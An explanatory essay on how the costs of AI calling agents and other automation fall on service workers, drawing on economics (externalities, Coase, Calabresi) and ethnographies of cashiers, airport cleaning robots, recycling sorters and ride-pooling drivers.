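# Who Carries the Costs When AI Agents Deal With Service Workers

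## The workers, the agents and the costs in question

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task by itself, such as phoning a business or settling a complaint. Agents that make phone calls became a consumer product in the autumn of 2026. Google's Call for Me works through phone menus and waits on hold for owners of some Pixel phones (Lilly, 2026, *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold*), and Meta's Muse phones US businesses for subscribers who pay $20 a month or more (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). Companies also run their own agents, which answer customers and hand over to a person when they fail. In both cases somebody, often a service worker, has to check, correct and smooth over what the software does. It is harder to say whether that worker also bears the cost, because an employer, a customer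 or the company behind the agent may absorb it.

An agent's user is the person it acts for, such as a diner who would rather not phone to book a table. The deployer is the company that offers the agent to the public or uses it in its own service. A service worker is a person whose job is to deal directly with customers, by phone, by chat or face to face. In *Pseudo-Automation*, a study of cashiers who work alongside self-checkout machines, Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) describe such workers as the main point of contact between an organization and its customers. They add that organizations have tended to reward these workers least and consider them the easiest to replace.

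Employer and deployer are sometimes the same company and sometimes strangers to each other, which matters a good deal for who can do anything about the costs. A hotel that puts an agent on its own booking line is both. When a traveler's agent phones the hotel, the deployer is a technology firm with which the hotel may have no dealings at all. (A guest who talks to the hotel's own agent is a customer and not its user, since that agent acts for the hotel.)

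### Four positions

A called worker answers a call placed by someone else's AI agent. In *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, Faisal (2026) retold the story of one such call to Bouchon Racine, a French restaurant whose co-owner answers the phone himself from 11 each morning. The caller sounded human but slightly off. The co-owner asked whether it was a bot, and when it confirmed that it was, he told it never to call again. He found this less satisfying than he had hoped because the bot did not argue back. The anecdote is secondhand, and an owner is freer to be rude to a caller than an employee is.

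Other workers deal with their own employer's agent, mostly when it fails and hands a conversation over to them, which is called escalation. Restaurants, for example, can rent software that answers their phones. HospoHub's buying guide *AI for Missed Restaurant Calls* (2026) lists plans that start at $249 and $399 a month. Such an agent takes bookings and orders, answers questions about the menu or opening hours, and passes anything tricky to staff. This could be a relief for a host on a busy night, because many calls never reach the desk. But the calls that do reach it are the tricky ones, perhaps from someone who has already explained the problem once. Cashiers described a similar sorting to Moradi and colleagues. They said that shoppers with easy purchases went to the machines, and the ordinary lanes became more demanding.

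A worker may also carry out an automated decision in front of the customer. On Shucle, a South Korean ride-pooling service that Hyundai Motor Group operates, software decides which passengers share a vehicle, which route it takes and who gets out first. For *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 Shucle drivers. When a new pickup delays the people already on board, they complain to the driver. "I apologize like I'm the one who's late," one driver said. A detour can be the right choice for the whole vehicle and still make one passenger late, so drivers apologize even when the software works as designed. Sohn and colleagues expect much the same for bank staff who face applicants after an automated loan rejection.

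Finally, a worker can make or rescue calls in an agent's name. In September 2026, Meta had contractors quietly place some of the calls its own employees had asked Muse to make, according to Katie Paul's Reuters report on KSL, *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. Koebler (2026) reported the same test in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*. Meta withdrew the feature, at least for a time, after employees objected.

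### Three costs in one phone call

Three kinds of work recur across these positions. Verification is checking whether a caller, a booking or an AI output is real and correct. Error correction is fixing what an automated system got wrong. Emotional labor is managing one's own feelings and the customer's as part of a paid job. A hypothetical call shows how closely the three are connected.

Dana is the host at a small restaurant. At half past six on a Thursday, four guests are waiting at her desk when the phone rings. A pleasant voice asks for a table for six on Friday, December 12. Dana notices a slight delay before each answer and asks whether she is speaking to a person. The caller says it is an AI assistant acting for a Ms. Hale. Dana asks for Ms. Hale's number and reads it back, because a no-show by a party of six would spoil the night's takings. She then sees on the calendar that December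 12 is a Saturday. The agent's instructions don't settle which night Ms. Hale meant, so Dana holds a table on both and makes a note to call her in the morning. She keeps her voice warm throughout, since Ms. Hale may read a transcript, and smiles at the four guests, one of whom has begun to look at his watch.

Asking the caller what it is and reading back the number are forms of verification. Holding two tables and phoning the next day are error correction, most of which happens after the call ends. The warm voice and the smile are emotional labor, and Dana does nearly all of it for people other than the agent.

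Human callers also get dates wrong and fail to show up for tables they booked, and some of them shout. An agent does not shout, and it may well give a name and number more clearly than a caller on a noisy street. The burden agents place on Dana is therefore the difference between this call and the one Ms. Hale would have made herself, plus the time spent on calls Ms. Hale would never have bothered to make. The difference could favor Dana, since an evening of calls from patient software that gets the date right would be easier for her than an evening of calls from the public. Any claim that agents burden or relieve workers needs this kind of comparison.

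The mix of costs also varies by position. Shucle's drivers do a great deal of emotional labor and often have no error to correct. Someone who takes over a conversation from an employer's agent may have to find out what it has already promised before continuing.

### Emotional labor and invisible work

Emotional labor has a narrower meaning than everyday speech gives it. The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild coined the term while studying flight attendants and bill collectors. Her book *The Managed Heart* (1983) defines it as "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display", which the worker sells for a wage. At Delta Airlines' training center, a pilot told recruits to smile and to mean it. Hochschild compared the attendants with a child laborer in a nineteenth-century wallpaper factory. The boy's feelings about wallpaper did not affect the rolls he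 helped produce, but an attendant's apparent pleasure in the job was part of what the airline sold.

The cost that worried Hochschild was estrangement, in which workers lose some of their hold on feelings that the employer puts to use. One attendant in her first year came off long trips exhausted and unable to stop giggling and chattering, as if she could not let go of the cheerfulness she had worked up for the passengers. Yet Hochschild did not treat emotional labor as harmful in itself. Customers don't want a surly waitress or a crabby bank clerk, and on this account the question of cost arises from what the worker gets in return. The idea also covers telephone work. Although the definition refers to face and body, Hochschild had "voice-to-voice" service in mind as well as face-to-face.

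Emotional labor is done for a wage. Many people now use the term for unpaid soothing among family and friends, a habit that *What is emotional labour and how do we get it wrong* (2022), an explainer from City St George's, a London university, sets out to correct. Hochschild calls this unpaid soothing emotion work. If Ms. Hale has to placate a friend because the dinner fell on the wrong night, she is doing emotion work, whereas Dana does emotional labor when she has to placate Ms. Hale as part of a paid job.

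Much of this effort leaves no record. In a 2011 preface, Hochschild described American hospitals where medical charts no longer recorded nurses listening to a patient's story or patting an arm, though nurses still did both. The general term is invisible work, meaning work that a service needs but that job descriptions, logs and pay do not reflect.

The standard account of invisible work is *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, which the sociologists Star and Strauss (1999) wrote for people who design computer systems for shared work. "No work is inherently either visible or invisible," they argued. People recognize work by its indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the indicators change with the setting. In one of their examples, elderly nuns in a convent, some of them bedridden, say prayers for people outside. The convent keeps a waiting list of requests, so a shorter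 list shows that the nuns have been working. Somewhere else, the same women might seem to be doing nothing useful.

Star and Strauss also showed that either the worker or the work can go unseen. A family may see the clean floor but talk across the maid as though she were not in the room. Everyone on a hospital ward could see the nurses, but hospitals routinely threw away their notes once the patient had gone home. Where managers judge a workplace by figures they collect from a distance, both the worker and the work can disappear. Dana is like the nurses, because her guests can see her but the phone log will show only one three-minute call. A contractor who books a haircut in Muse's name is more like the maid, since the user gets the appointment and may never learn that a person arranged it.

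Two other ideas in the same article are relevant to agents. Star and Strauss used the term articulation work for the effort that gets things back on course when something unexpected happens, and they held that tidy models of a job leave it out. They also took from the social critic Ivan Illich the idea that technical help moves work instead of eliminating it, sometimes to the machine and just as often to other workers. They argued this from cases and did not measure it, so "just as often" is not an estimate of how much of an agent's work comes back to people.

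Workers do not always gain when their work is recorded. To win recognition for their work, a group of nurses in Iowa classified everything nurses do, and Star and Strauss noted the risk that more visibility would bring more paperwork and closer surveillance. Some work may stay invisible because the people who do it prefer that, which makes it awkward to count.

### Who did not choose what

Workers in all four positions can truthfully complain that they did not choose the system, but they would mean different things by it.

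When an agent phones a worker, the worker's employer did not choose the agent either. Ms. Hale picked the agent that phoned Dana, and Dana's employer has never dealt with the company that built it. The restaurant can refuse such calls, but it risks losing a party of six. Some businesses do refuse. KSL reported that one Meta employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up on Muse. But a restaurant cannot retrain somebody else's agent or insist that it check the calendar before dialing.

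A worker who takes over from the employer's own agent is in a more familiar position. The employer signed the contract, pays the subscription and keeps any savings. The worker may have had no say in the decision, but can at least complain to a manager, who can switch the agent off.

The Shucle drivers' lack of choice extends to individual decisions. They have little access to the logic behind a route but must still explain it to passengers. However, a driver may have known what the job involved. Sohn and colleagues interviewed the drivers 18 to 22 months after the service started in each region, and the drivers had worked there for about 15 months on average, so a typical driver had joined a service that already ran this way. Not having chosen the system is a weaker complaint from someone who took the job with it in place than from someone whose existing job changed.

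The same applies more strongly to contractors who place calls for an agent, since their job would not exist without it. But they do not choose how the deployer presents their work, or whether the person who answers the phone learns who is calling and why.

Other parties may carry part of the cost in the worker's place. The user does when an agent reaches its limits. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explained that Google's calling agent cannot give a card number or pay over the phone, so the diner has to sort out any deposit a restaurant wants. A deployer pays when it hires contractors to get calls through. Dana's employer pays her for the three minutes on the phone and loses money on whichever table stays empty. The four guests at her desk lose time waiting, which nobody records.

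The costs may well be divided differently from one position to the next. An employer who bought a poor answering agent can cancel it, but Dana's employer has no way to bill Ms. Hale's technology company. The division can also change for the same worker from night to night. If Dana earns an hourly wage and the restaurant is quiet, she loses very little by taking the call, and the owner pays for her time. If the call cuts into her break, or the man with the watch leaves a smaller tip, she bears some of the cost.

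## What economic theory says about who ends up paying

Two ideas from economics help explain a case like Dana's. An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it and aren't compensated. A factory owner who considers the price of coal but not the soot on the neighbors' washing will burn more coal than one who also has to pay for their laundry. Incidence describes who bears a cost after everyone has passed on what they can. A landlord may raise the rent to cover a new tax, in which case the tenants bear the tax even though the landlord writes the check.

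Phone calls to a business have always involved a small externality, because the caller decides to place the call and someone at the business spends time on it whether or not it leads to a sale. AI agents can change the number and length of these calls. Economists use the term "incidence" for how a cost is ultimately divided, and the worker who answers the phone is only one of the parties who might bear it.

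### Hold time as a price

Phoning a salon is free, but the caller has to wait on hold and then talk to whoever answers. Economists treat that time as part of the price. Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, argued that people almost always want less of a thing as its price goes up, and meant price "in its widest sense". His example was a restaurant on the far side of a dangerous road, which fewer people cross as the danger grows. A footbridge would keep them out of the traffic and presumably bring the restaurant more customers. Similarly, an AI agent that phones the salon would spare people the hold music and presumably lead to more calls.

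The economist Yoram Barzel developed a theory of rationing by waiting in 1974. Lecture notes on it from Clemson University (2005) describe a queue as a way to let people work for a good by standing in line, though nobody receives the product of that work. If a salon charged $1 to answer the phone, it would have the dollar, but nobody gains the four minutes a caller spends on hold. An agent that does the waiting therefore saves time that would otherwise be wasted, and anyone arguing against such agents has to start by acknowledging that benefit.

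But waiting also limited the number of calls, and the agent removes that limit along with the waste. Each call still takes three minutes of the worker's time. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* applies Barzel's approach to settlers who raced to claim homesteads, using data on more than 73,000 claims. When racing became easier, people raced faster, but the amount of land stayed the same.

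### Twelve calls for one haircut

In an invented example, Ms. Hale wants a haircut. Salon staff cost $20 an hour, so each three-minute call costs the salon $1. If she phones salons herself, she calls three and spends 12 minutes, which she values at $4. Her agent phones 12 salons and finds a price $3 lower than she would.

Ms. Hale gains $7, of which $4 is time and $3 is the cheaper haircut. The salons as a group lose $12, because answering nine more calls costs them $9 and they take in $3 less for the haircut. Together, she and the salons are $5 worse off.

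The $3 drops out of the total because it only moves from the salons to Ms. Hale. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), a study of AI buyers in a simulated market with two sellers, similarly separates consumer gains due to lower payments to firms from gains due to lower costs or a better match. If the cheaper salon had an empty chair that afternoon, some of the $3 might be a real saving. Without the $3, the comparison is between $4 of saved time and $1 for every call beyond the original three.

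| Salons the agent phones | Ms. Hale's time saved | Extra staff cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4 | $0 | +$4 |
| 7 | $4 | $4 | $0 |
| 12 | $4 | $9 | −$5 |

The total breaks even at seven calls. If Ms. Hale only phones her usual salon, nobody loses, because the agent makes the one call she would have made, she saves about $1.33 worth of time, and the salon spends the same $1 as before.

Nothing in Ms. Hale's position tells her to stop at seven, however. By hand, a fourth call would cost her $1.33 in time, so she would make it only if she expected to save more than that. The agent's twelfth call costs her nothing extra, which means that even a slim chance of saving a quarter justifies it. (This ignores the agent's subscription and computing costs, which may put some limit on the calls.)

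Salons also have a reason to keep answering. Suppose a haircut leaves a salon $20 after its other costs. If customers phone three salons each, one call in three brings a booking, so a call is worth about $6.67. At 12 calls per haircut, a call is worth $1.67, which is still more than the dollar it costs to answer. A salon would do better not to answer only if there were more than 20 calls per haircut. Below that, each salon gains by answering, although the salons together sell no more haircuts than before and spend more on selling them.

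### When every user has an agent

Several economists have described this mechanism in general terms. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that an agent can request many quotes at once and keep negotiating for longer than a person would. They also expect people to use agents for things they would not have thought worth doing themselves. Their example of the resulting externality is hiring. When AI makes it almost effortless to tailor an application, employers may receive too many applications, spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the right person. They call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, leave open whether agents that search for their users might cause "equilibrium congestion" in markets that match people with each other, meaning crowding that persists once everyone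 has adjusted to it, and whether this could erase the gains from easier search.

Some evidence suggests that people make more requests when requests are easier to make. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, cite a study from Boston, where reports rose by 33 percent after the city introduced an app for requesting municipal services. They also collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in demand to the public's use of AI. Half of the cases involved both more requests and more complex ones, and some letters in German social court cases ran to over 4,000 pages. Complexity matters for phone work because longer calls can burden a host, as more calls can. But Schmitz and colleagues selected cases where somebody had already blamed AI, and they make no claim about how much of the demand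 AI caused. Nearly all the cases involved AI-written text that people submitted themselves, not agents making phone calls.

When sending is almost free, as with email, the harm to recipients can far exceed the senders' gain. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brought spammers and the merchants they advertised about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue. The ratio is far lower in the salon example, where the salons lose $12 and Ms. Hale gains $7. Unlike spam, a booking call also comes on behalf of someone who wants a haircut.

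Call centers may see something in between. In *How AI Agents are Reshaping the Contact Centre*, Cuthbertson (2026), a consultant in the business, forecasts that a cancelled flight that once led to a handful of contacts could lead to dozens, as a traveler's agent pursues a new flight and compensation from several providers at once. Cuthbertson also expects companies to meet the extra traffic with agents of their own, in which case much of it would never reach a person.

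*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) offers a newer model of how agents might ration a person's attention. Several agents share one human, who can answer at most one question per period. Each agent can look for missing information itself, do other work or ask. When every question has a price for the attention it takes from the other agents, they search more and ask less when the human's attention is scarce. The saving over a policy that ignores the crowding grows with the number of tasks. A host with one phone line is in much the same position as that human. But the model concerns an organization that delegates work to its own agents, so somebody has a reason to set the price, whereas no one is in charge of both Ms. Hale's agent and the phones of 12 salons.

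### The case that agents lighten the load

The salon example assumes that an agent's call takes as long as a human's, which may well be wrong. An accurate agent has the date, name and phone number ready, and doesn't ask the host to wait while it checks with someone about the date. If calls lasted a minute and 45 seconds instead of three minutes, 12 of them would cost the salons $7, leaving the total unchanged. At one minute each, the total would rise by $3, even with four times as many calls.

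Many of the calls are also unnecessary. An agent can read a website or use an online booking page before it phones, while a person may find it easier to call. If nine of the 12 salons list their prices and free slots online, the agent can compare all 12 by phoning only three, so the salons answer no more calls than they used to. Shahidi and colleagues expect new channels that give agents prices in a form software can read, and these could further reduce the routine enquiries that staff handle.

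Hold time also deters calls that a business would like to get. A diner who doesn't want to wait on hold may not bother to cancel, leaving a table for six empty on a Friday. An agent that cancels the day before gives the restaurant a chance to fill it. New bookings can be worth even more. In another invented example, a haircut is worth $50 to someone who would otherwise have skipped it and costs the salon $30 to provide. The booking creates $20 of value, which would cover 20 calls at $1 each. The people who give up may also be the ones most harmed by doing so. Schmitz and colleagues make this point about government services, where fees and other obstacles deter poorer and less digitally literate people most.

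Formal models of search support this view. In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), cheaper and more informative search helps consumers find promising options and avoid poor matches. Feedback from early customers also guides later ones. If agents shared what they learned, later users' agents would have less to ask. In *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026), a lower cost of inspecting products raises the chance of a match, and both consumers and firms as a group gain. Firms in this model can also pay for an agent's inspections.

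The last result does not apply directly to phone calls, because in that model the searcher bears the whole cost of each inspection. When the inspection is a phone call to a salon, the staff bear part of the cost, and the agent lowers only the searcher's part. The model therefore fits an agent that reads web pages better than one that makes phone calls.

A lower total cost can also come with an unequal split. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 480 people in 36 groups chose between roads that became less attractive as more travelers used them. Groups without agents stayed close to an even balance. People who shared the roads with AI agents drifted toward the road the agents avoided. Collective costs were lower, but humans and agents did not bear them equally.

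### From the business to the worker

Suppose agents do add work, and a salon gets 20 extra calls a day. The calls take an hour of staff time, or $20 at the hypothetical wage. This costs nobody much in a quiet salon, but in a busy one, who bears the cost depends on how the salon pays its staff.

An hourly host who answers calls from AI agents works harder for the same wage. Few owners would hire someone to cover an hour of calls spread out in three-minute pieces, so the host fits them in between customers and the payroll doesn't change. In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, a review of the Marxist tradition of labor process theory, Qin and Cheon (2026) explain that an employer buys a worker's capacity to work for an agreed period, but the wage doesn't fix how much effort the worker puts in.

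A tipped server who covers the phone can lose money, because guests tip for attention and callers do not tip. Piece-rate workers, such as some of Alibaba's customer-service staff, earn less per hour when each piece takes longer. Someone who gets $1 per finished conversation earns $20 an hour if conversations last three minutes. If an AI agent settles the easy ones and the rest take five minutes, the worker earns $12 an hour.

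Once staff can't handle any more calls, the owner has to hire or lose bookings. A salon with 40 customers a day could recover the $20 by adding 50 cents to each haircut, so customers who never use an agent would help pay for those who do. But when an agent compares 12 prices, a salon that raises its price alone risks losing customers. If all the salons get the same extra calls, they all face pressure to charge more, and customers probably end up paying most of the cost. By this reasoning, the cost of a small increase in calls tends to fall on workers, and the cost of a large one on owners and then customers.

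In theory, if the job becomes more tiring, fewer people will want it at the old wage, and employers will have to offer more. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential. It depends on workers knowing how hard a job is before they take it and having somewhere better to go. A host may not find out how many agents phone a restaurant until the first Friday shift. If agents phone every restaurant in town, moving to another one doesn't help, and wages rise only once people leave this kind of work altogether. Qin and Cheon also describe Marx's argument that competition for scarce jobs weakens workers' bargaining power. Workers will also find it hard to bring up an extra hour of phone calls at a pay review when no record shows it.

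### Coase on bargaining

If the calls cost restaurants more than they are worth to users, the two sides might make a deal. This idea comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which begins by rejecting the usual question of how to stop A from harming B, because stopping A also harms A. Coase wrote that "the problem is to avoid the more serious harm", which here means comparing the calls Dana would be spared if every agent were blocked with the convenience Ms. Hale would lose.

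Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbor's crops. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three steers destroy six, so at $1 a ton the third steer does $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser is legally liable, keeping the third steer is worthwhile only if the extra meat covers that $3 and the steer's other costs. If there is no liability, the farmer would pay the cattle-raiser up to $3 not to keep the third steer. Keeping it means giving up that $3, so the steer costs the cattle-raiser the same either way. The herd is the same size under both rules, and only the division of the money differs.

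Here the restaurant is in the farmer's position and the agent company is in the cattle-raiser's. If an extra call costs the restaurant $1, a company that had to pay for it would place only the calls worth more than $1 to it and its users. A company that didn't have to pay would drop the same calls, because it could collect up to $1 from the restaurant for each call it didn't place.

All this assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". According to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, economists embraced the first four sections of the article, about seven and a half of its 44 pages, and gave less attention to the rest, which is the part that matters for phone calls. To make a deal, Coase wrote, people have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Dana's employer would have to discover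 which company is behind a call, reach someone there with the power to agree and then count the calls. No one will do that for a dollar a call. When bargaining costs too much, the legal starting point decides the outcome, and if agents may call for free, they will place calls worth ten cents that cost a dollar to answer.

Coase saw the firm as one way around the problem, because a single owner can weigh both sides without a contract between them. A restaurant with its own answering agent fits this description, since the owner pays for both the software and the staff. But the owner bears only the costs that show up in payroll. If the host has a worse evening for the same money, the externality has moved inside the firm. A deal between the restaurant and an outside company also leaves out some costs, since Dana is not a party to it and the dollar would go to her employer.

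### Calabresi on the cheapest cost avoider

When making a deal costs too much, somebody has to decide who should bear the loss. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggest that for accidents and pollution, efficiency means putting costs on the party that "can most cheaply avoid them". This party is usually called the cheapest cost avoider, a term that goes back to Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents*. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranks Calabresi's book as the most important on tort theory in fifty years.

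The agent company is clearly better placed to prevent the wrong date in Dana's call. It can add one check that compares the weekday with the calendar and asks the user about any mismatch before dialing, which helps every restaurant, while Dana can only catch the mistake one call at a time. The restaurant could prevent a call asking whether the kitchen opens on Mondays by posting its hours online, which takes a few minutes. The company again looks better placed to limit the number of calls, since it can see that its agents have phoned the same desk 30 times in one evening.

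Calabresi and Melamed also argue that when nobody is sure who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily correct a mistaken assignment by making a deal. An agent company can publish one offer to every restaurant, while a restaurant would have to approach each company separately. This too favors charging the company, though that conclusion rests on guesses about what each side can do cheaply.

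The form of the rule also matters. A property rule, in Calabresi and Melamed's terms, would let an agent phone only businesses that had agreed, at a price they accepted. A liability rule would let it phone anyone and pay a sum set by the state, much as some places fine alarm owners for false alarms. Collecting consent from thousands of salons might stop useful calls along with wasteful ones, so a liability rule seems to suit small sums better. Shahidi and colleagues describe something close to it on the web, where the network company Cloudflare lets site owners charge AI agents for visits. They call the logic Pigouvian, after the economist Pigou, because those who impose a cost on others pay for it.

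In the salon example, a fee of $1 per call would turn Ms. Hale's $7 gain from 12 calls into a $5 loss, and the salons would break even. With three calls she would still gain $1, so she would have a reason to limit her agent. A salon that wants her business might waive the fee, and if its rivals did the same, the extra calls would return.

Calabresi and Melamed stress that a right makes whoever receives it richer. Here the right would belong to the business. Dana would gain if the fee led to fewer calls, but the fee itself would go to her employer, who could keep it or spend it on a second host for Friday nights.

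## Ethnographies of service workers around automation

The salon example priced a worker's burden at three minutes of wages per call, but left open what the worker does in those minutes and whether anyone else would notice. Ethnographers study people in their ordinary surroundings by watching and talking to them, often for months. Since the late 2010s, several have studied people who work beside automated systems. Some of this research is ethnography only in a loose sense, because the researchers interviewed workers without watching them work. The systems were self-checkout machines, cleaning robots, sorting robots and software that plans routes for shared vehicles. None could hold a conversation, so the findings apply to AI agents only by analogy.

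### The cashier behind the self-checkout

Mateescu and Elish (2019) begin *AI in Context* with a scene from a suburban supermarket. One of them put a bunch of bananas on a self-checkout scanner, and the weight and price came up at once. When she told the attendant how smart the machine was, the attendant laughed. "I saw what you had and put in the code myself," the attendant said, and pointed to her own workstation. Mateescu and Elish use the term "human infrastructure" for people like the attendant, without whom an automated system would not work properly.

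The study covered farming as well as groceries, with 15 interviews and about ten hours of observation in early 2018, so its grocery findings draw on fewer than 15 interviews with unionized workers and managers in Los Angeles. Lisa, a cashier with 24 years in the trade, watched over six self-checkout machines at a busy Ralphs supermarket. Shoppers who got stuck seldom asked her for help. They froze, and she had to read their body language and step in, often just to point at the "Credit" button, while other shoppers came up with questions. A sales manager said that stores wanted their most experienced cashiers in this role because the store loses anything a shopper fails to scan. Managers were reluctant to call a technician when the cash dispensers jammed, so another cashier, Luis, saved the store a repair bill by unjamming them himself, although this was not part of his job.

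Managers and cashiers disagreed about what the self-checkout machines were for. One store manager said they freed cashiers to do other work in the store. Cashiers said management kept too few staffed lanes open so that long lines would push shoppers to the machines, and one store was working toward a target of 30 percent of shoppers at self-checkout. Mateescu and Elish had no staffing records to settle the matter.

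Moradi and colleagues call this kind of technology pseudo-automation, because the machine passes the cashier's task to a customer, who does it without pay or training. They interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 US states over Zoom. They recruited the first ten through a worker-rights organization and an online forum called r/retailhell, which might attract people who dislike their jobs. They therefore recruited the other twelve through a Facebook advertisement aimed at people who listed cashiering or similar work as their occupation. They noticed no meaningful difference between the two groups.

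A self-checkout attendant oversees several customers at once and mostly deals with those who have a problem, whereas a cashier at a staffed lane serves one customer at a time and most purchases go through without trouble. One cashier went to help a self-checkout customer who had rung up organic lemons instead of regular ones. She noticed two unpaid items in the customer's bag and asked about them, and the customer started cursing at her. Later, two women who had left meat at the bottom of their cart asked why she was watching them. At a staffed lane, she would have scanned the lemons and the meat herself and had no reason to suspect the customers.

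Moradi and colleagues use the term relational patchwork for the work of mending such quarrels. Cashiers described two ways of doing it:

- **Scapegoating** means blaming the machine. When a customer at a health-food store walked out without paying, staff ran after them and said that the card hadn't gone through. A dollar-store cashier in New York told frustrated customers that everything was automated and that he was only a kind of manual. They usually answered, "Stupid computers."
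- **Hyperservicing** means watching people under cover of helping them. A worker at a home-improvement store described asking suspected thieves what they were building with all those tools until they abandoned their carts.

Cashiers can scapegoat the machine because it has a reputation for mistakes. If shoppers came to believe that it was nearly always right, an alert would amount to an accusation, and the cashier could no longer blame a glitch. Moradi and colleagues therefore expect that more accurate machines could cause fewer problems overall but worse confrontations, though they have not tested this.

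Several cashiers liked the machines. Some stores timed transactions at the staffed lanes, and customers in line grew impatient with the cashier, while shoppers at self-checkout set their own pace. One former cashier enjoyed the rhythm of a rush followed by a lull when she could clean up. Another, at a gas station that also served food, said the machines gave her time to make drinks and stock shelves. But when the manager of a small store on a military base asked to replace a worker who had retired, the general manager installed a self-checkout machine and jokingly called it "your third employee."

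### Robots that need minding

The term "relational patchwork" builds on *Patchwork* (Fox, Shorey and colleagues, 2023), which studied two places in the United States that handle waste and found workers continually calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing new AI systems. The paper defines patchwork as the human labor that fills the gap "between what AI purports to do and what it actually accomplishes". Janitors and recycling sorters seldom have customers to placate, so these cases concern error correction more than emotional labor. The fieldwork was also much longer than in the checkout studies.

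Four floor-cleaning robots with ultraviolet lamps for disinfection arrived at a Rust Belt airport early in the pandemic. In *Stories from the Frontline*, Kang and Fox (2022) followed the robots and the people around them for 20 months, observing and interviewing managers and engineers, holding two workshops with 16 janitors, and shadowing two staff members for half a day each. One morning before the day shift, janitors in the break room complained that they never knew where the robots were. "I can't tend to the robots all the time!" one shouted. "I'm not wearing roller skates." Another rolled their eyes and said the robots added ten more minutes to the routine.

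The robots needed quiet, predictable floors, which an airport doesn't have. Passengers jumped in front of them or tried to ride them, and new signs blocked their mapped paths. When a robot stopped, it often spilled water, and a worker had to mop it up before a traveler slipped. Moradi and colleagues, summarizing *Patchwork*, call this compensating patchwork, in which workers make up for what the machine failed to do. Workers also do observation patchwork, or "babysitting the robots", and collaborative patchwork, in which they adjust the machine or its surroundings until the two fit.

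Some airport staff took the scrubbers off a cleaning robot or emptied its water tank so that it would stop breaking down. The robot could then roll through the terminal with its lamp on, and it would have looked to passengers as if it were cleaning, though it wasn't picking up any dirt.

That may have been good enough for some of the people in charge. The airport's marketing team wanted to reassure travelers that it was safe to fly, and administrators kept the robots out during the busy day shift, when people could see them. The airport got the robots for free, and in exchange the manufacturer could test early versions of its software in the building. The janitors had no part in this arrangement, but they cleaned up after the robots. Their shift managers had difficulties too. One of them, who had more training on the robots than anybody else, circled five of the 14 tasks on the airport's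 maintenance checklist because nobody had taught him how to do them.

The other site was a recycling plant in the South, where robots with suction grippers pick valuable plastics off a conveyor belt. *Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them* (2023), an article from the Moody College of Communication, describes the fieldwork. A human sorter had to stand beside the robots nearly all the time to collect what they dropped or missed. The sorters, almost all of them Latina women, checked the machines every ten minutes and made their own tools for freeing stuck trash. "But they're not getting paid any differently," said Samantha Shorey, one of the researchers. The women told her colleague Dominique Montiel Valle that they were proud of the work. Executives came once a month to admire the robots and took less notice of the sorters.

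### When the software is right

A better robot would spill less water, but much of the Shucle drivers' trouble comes from decisions that are already correct.

Sohn and colleagues interviewed the drivers for 40 to 60 minutes each, five in Sejong and eleven in Paju. The typical driver was a man in his late fifties. The researchers had collected the interviews for a wider study of algorithmic management, and reanalyzed them to learn what drivers do when a decision differs from what a passenger expects. They call this frontstage mediation work, after the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between what the audience of a performance sees and what goes on behind it. They found four practices, and a driver may need more than one of them for a single detour.

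"When a detour appears on the screen, I already start watching the passenger's reaction," one driver said, meaning in the rearview mirror. The driver is anticipating friction before saying or doing anything. If the passenger starts to sigh, the driver absorbs the frustration and apologizes, partly for fear that the passenger will delete the app.

If a passenger asks what is going on, the driver has to explain. Some drivers said that another passenger had joined, some that routes change because the service pools riders, and some that this was the most efficient route overall. These are reasonable guesses, but drivers cannot check them. Drivers also adjust how they carry out the system's decisions, taking shortcuts or letting people off near a stop instead of at it. One admitted to speeding to make up for accumulated delays, which puts the driver and everyone else on the road at risk to meet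 an arrival estimate.

Debugging would not eliminate this work, because even a perfect routing system would make some passengers late. The operator could reduce it, for instance by giving passengers a more cautious arrival time or showing them the reason for a detour in the app. It might also pay drivers for the extra effort. But it would first have to know about the effort, and Sohn and colleagues found that neither the system's logs nor the job description records it. At most, the logs show that a driver left the assigned route, which can look like disobedience.

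### Who takes the blame

Passengers' ratings count toward a driver's evaluation, so a passenger who is annoyed with the routing can damage the record of a driver who did not choose the route. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names people in this position after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

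Elish's first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A filter clogged, a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left in a crucial part of the system, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that press coverage focused more on them than on the control room's designers or the managers who had known for weeks about problems with the filters.

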